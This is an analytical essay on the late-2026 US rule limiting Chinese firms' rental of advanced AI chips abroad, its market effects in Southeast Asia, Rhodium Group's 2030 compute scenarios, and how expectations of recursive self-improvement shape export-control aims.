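The first part concerns data centres anywhere abroad that serve companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. A company's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. The threshold of 12 million TPP equals the computing power of roughly 300 Nvidia B200s. It also applies to what the rule calls linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading Chinese customers over several connected sites, as Morrison Foerster explain.

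Ordinary commercial users can easily exceed that limit. The Carnegie Endowment cites a report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, more than seven times the limit, to train AI for finance and science. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next, because it considers them less of a threat.

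The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries unacceptably high. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian telecommunications company therefore needs a licence to fill its own data centre with Nvidia chips, while an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without one. The American company would still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

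This exemption partly reconciles the two aims. It keeps US chips and cloud services available in the five countries while restricting the operators that BIS trusts less. But it favours American companies over local ones, which governments that want their own AI industries may resent. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing. This warning gives those countries a reason to worry about relying on American technology, even though US officials want them to rely on it.

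A third part makes it harder for chip designers from certain countries to use foreign factories. This limits what Nvidia's Chinese competitors can produce, which serves both the aim of a smaller Chinese compute stock and the aim of greater Chinese reliance on US chips. It may not reduce Huawei's share, though, because Huawei already makes its processors at SMIC, and Chinese rivals that lose access to foreign factories will have to compete with it for SMIC's limited capacity.

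How much the rule slows the spread of US technology depends largely on how many licences BIS grants. BIS reviews applications to serve Chinese customers case by case, so it could block nearly all rentals or approve a steady flow of them. The rule covers far fewer countries than the caps in the AI Diffusion Framework would have.

### The first weeks

The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The figures come from Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing power. Its chief executive, Ronit Jain, says data centres in Asia that had been serving Chinese companies now have spare capacity and are offering it to American customers.

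If American companies take that capacity, the chips will stay in use and the rule will shift computing power from China to its rivals. That seems likely while demand is strong. The rental price is still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, and new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. The conflict between limiting China and selling US technology would be much greater if the chips had no other customers.

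A B300 server sells for up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. At that price, if the server holds the usual eight chips, each chip costs $425,000, about as much as renting one abroad for nearly seven years at the November price. The rule cannot have caused all of that, because dealers in China were already asking very high prices in October. But at these prices, it would be expensive for Chinese companies to replace rented chips with smuggled ones.

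South-East Asian countries have more to lose. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *Sudden chill amid a boom*). *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that about 32 per cent of the working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Banks in the region are the largest known lenders to these projects, with 31 per cent of the syndicated loans. Some of the losses will therefore fall on the local businesses that Washington wants as customers.

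Malaysia has cooperated so far. Stan reports that it told 117 approved data-centre projects to comply, and CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that it advised operators not to serve seven companies that Washington had blacklisted, including Megaspeed. This suggests that countries will accept considerable restrictions to keep access to American chips while Huawei has few to offer them, though it does not show that they will still do so in 2030.

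The first reports of effects on Chinese developers come from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People familiar with the matter said that Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or longer between releases if it loses its overseas computing power.

A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every 12 months. Slowing from six months to 12 would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. China's lag would probably grow by less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between.

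Moonshot's expectation assumes that the company loses all its access, which may not happen. Its suppliers might get licences. It could also rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres, which would help it serve users but not train a large model.

Z.AI's delay is easier to mistake for an effect of the rule. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said that better safeguards against distillation had delayed it, and that the computing restrictions could now push the release into early 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it cannot explain much of the delay before then. On 23 November Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.4, which the company says matches models about three or four times its size. Distillation safeguards and chip controls can both lengthen the US lead, but only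 chip controls force Washington to choose between that aim and chip sales.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate the effects of two policies by 2030. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies in any country.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach. Chinese companies may rent US chips abroad, but they have to do so through the large American cloud companies. In the second, Trump and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop much of the smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The ratio then doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. Rhodium combines each policy with weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production:

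| Policy | US–China ratio in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese output | 2030, strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

A ratio can make the differences look larger or smaller than they are. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power in 2030 under either policy. Under the transactional approach, China then has 20 units if its factories do badly and 33 if they do well. Under strict enforcement, it has 6 or 20. Strict enforcement therefore reduces China's total by 13 or 14 units, and weak factory output reduces it by about the same amount under either policy. By this arithmetic, American policy and Chinese manufacturing affect China's computing power about equally.

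The table also helps test the argument that controls backfire by pushing China to make its own chips. If that argument is completely right, strict enforcement leads to strong Chinese output and the transactional approach leads to weak output, so the ratio in 2030 would be 5 either way. Strict enforcement would give the United States a far larger advantage in 2027, but Huawei would be a much stronger competitor by 2030. If American policy has little effect on Chinese output, strict enforcement gives the higher ratio in both years.

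Both scenarios require Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated rental, which it has not yet done. Strict enforcement will not stop smuggling if inspectors cannot find the chips, and the transactional approach fails if Chinese companies can rent chips more cheaply from providers that do not vet their customers.

Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddled compromise between the two, because Trump's advisers disagree and the US government fears Chinese retaliation. Garcia Herrero notes that the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Half-measures could hurt the United States, because China would keep much of its computing power and still work towards self-reliance, while American companies would lose some of their Chinese sales.

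### Why expectations about AI affect the choice of aim

The dispute is partly about when computing power will matter most. Goujon and Reynolds trace this disagreement over timing to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Developers already use AI to write code and tune their chips. In its full form, models would build their successors without human help. Goujon and Reynolds say this is not yet possible but may be getting close.

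A laboratory whose models do the research can use more chips to run more AI researchers, which then build better models, so an early advantage in computing power could grow very quickly. For someone who expects this within a year or two, the most important figure in Rhodium's table is the ratio for 2027. Huawei's market share in 2030 would matter little, since the decisive progress would already have happened. Chhabra also gives a practical reason to concentrate on chips, which he calls the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. A government can restrict chip shipments through licensing much more easily than it can stop ideas from spreading.

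The weakest assumption here is that the first country to reach full recursive self-improvement would gain a lasting lead. Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of American ones despite having far fewer chips, partly by using published research and perhaps by copying models' outputs. They might do the same with the first self-improving system's discoveries, though they would have much less to copy if its developer kept both the system and the discoveries secret. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* identifies another doubtful assumption behind strict controls, that American technology will always be better than everyone else's.

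Some people who expect rapid AI progress also want the United States to slow it down. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that safety work needed time to keep up. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

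A country with a rival close behind cannot slow down much and stay ahead unless the rival slows down too. Suppose American laboratories are 12 months away from some dangerous capability at their current pace, and Chinese laboratories, at the average lag of seven months, are 19 months away. If the Americans halve their speed, they will need 24 months and the Chinese will get there first. To stay ahead, the United States would need Chinese progress to slow by more than about 21%. Chip controls are one way to cause such a slowdown.

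Amodei (2026) repeated his view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Washington should seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. By 7 December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

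In this argument, the purpose of the controls is to gain time for safety work, which is not among the five official aims. A longer lead would count as success only if American companies used part of it to slow down. Without limits on the pace of development that apply to all of them, each could use the extra time to try to outdo the others. Amodei accepts that slowing down takes coordination, and that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

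The plan also depends on Chinese developers not keeping pace by other means. Those who learn from American models would slow down somewhat if American developers did, even without controls. But chip controls would have little effect if Chinese developers could make up for scarce hardware with better methods. The required slowdown of a fifth is also a guess based on one set of numbers.

Withholding chips may also make it harder to reach an agreement with China. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Stan (2026) reports the Chinese government's hostile response in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China has less reason to accept limits on its own models if the controls remain in place whatever it does. Supporters could reply that the controls pressure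 Beijing to negotiate, but that works only if Washington is prepared to relax them in return.

### If progress is gradual

People who expect AI to improve gradually tend to care more about markets. Jensen Huang treats self-improvement as another normal step in AI development, according to Rhodium Group, and thinks tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips. The best argument for this view is that no single year will decide the outcome. A large advantage in 2027 matters little if it disappears by 2030, while customers and programmers who have learned to use American products may stay with them for decades. The Cipher Brief makes a similar point about the original controls, which it says gained time but also helped create a separate Chinese AI industry.

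Not everyone fits neatly into these two groups. Someone who expects slow progress may still want to keep American chips from the Chinese military. But a change in when someone expects very capable AI can be enough to change their aim. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman made much the same point in January 2026, when they tied the case for the tightest controls to rapid progress towards superintelligence.

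The weakest assumption of the gradual view is that Beijing will let Chinese companies become dependent on American chips. In 2026 it kept most of the H200s out, although Chinese companies wanted them. Even if dependence grew, any US attempt to use it as leverage would give China another reason to end that dependence.

Rhodium's transactional scenario would test this assumption better than the H200 sales have. Beijing has been more tolerant of American chips that Chinese companies use abroad, and a company that rents them does not have to get them past Chinese customs. American cloud companies would also keep control of the chips, so Washington could order those companies to end the service. Until then, Chinese developers would have more computing power, and they could keep any models they trained with it.
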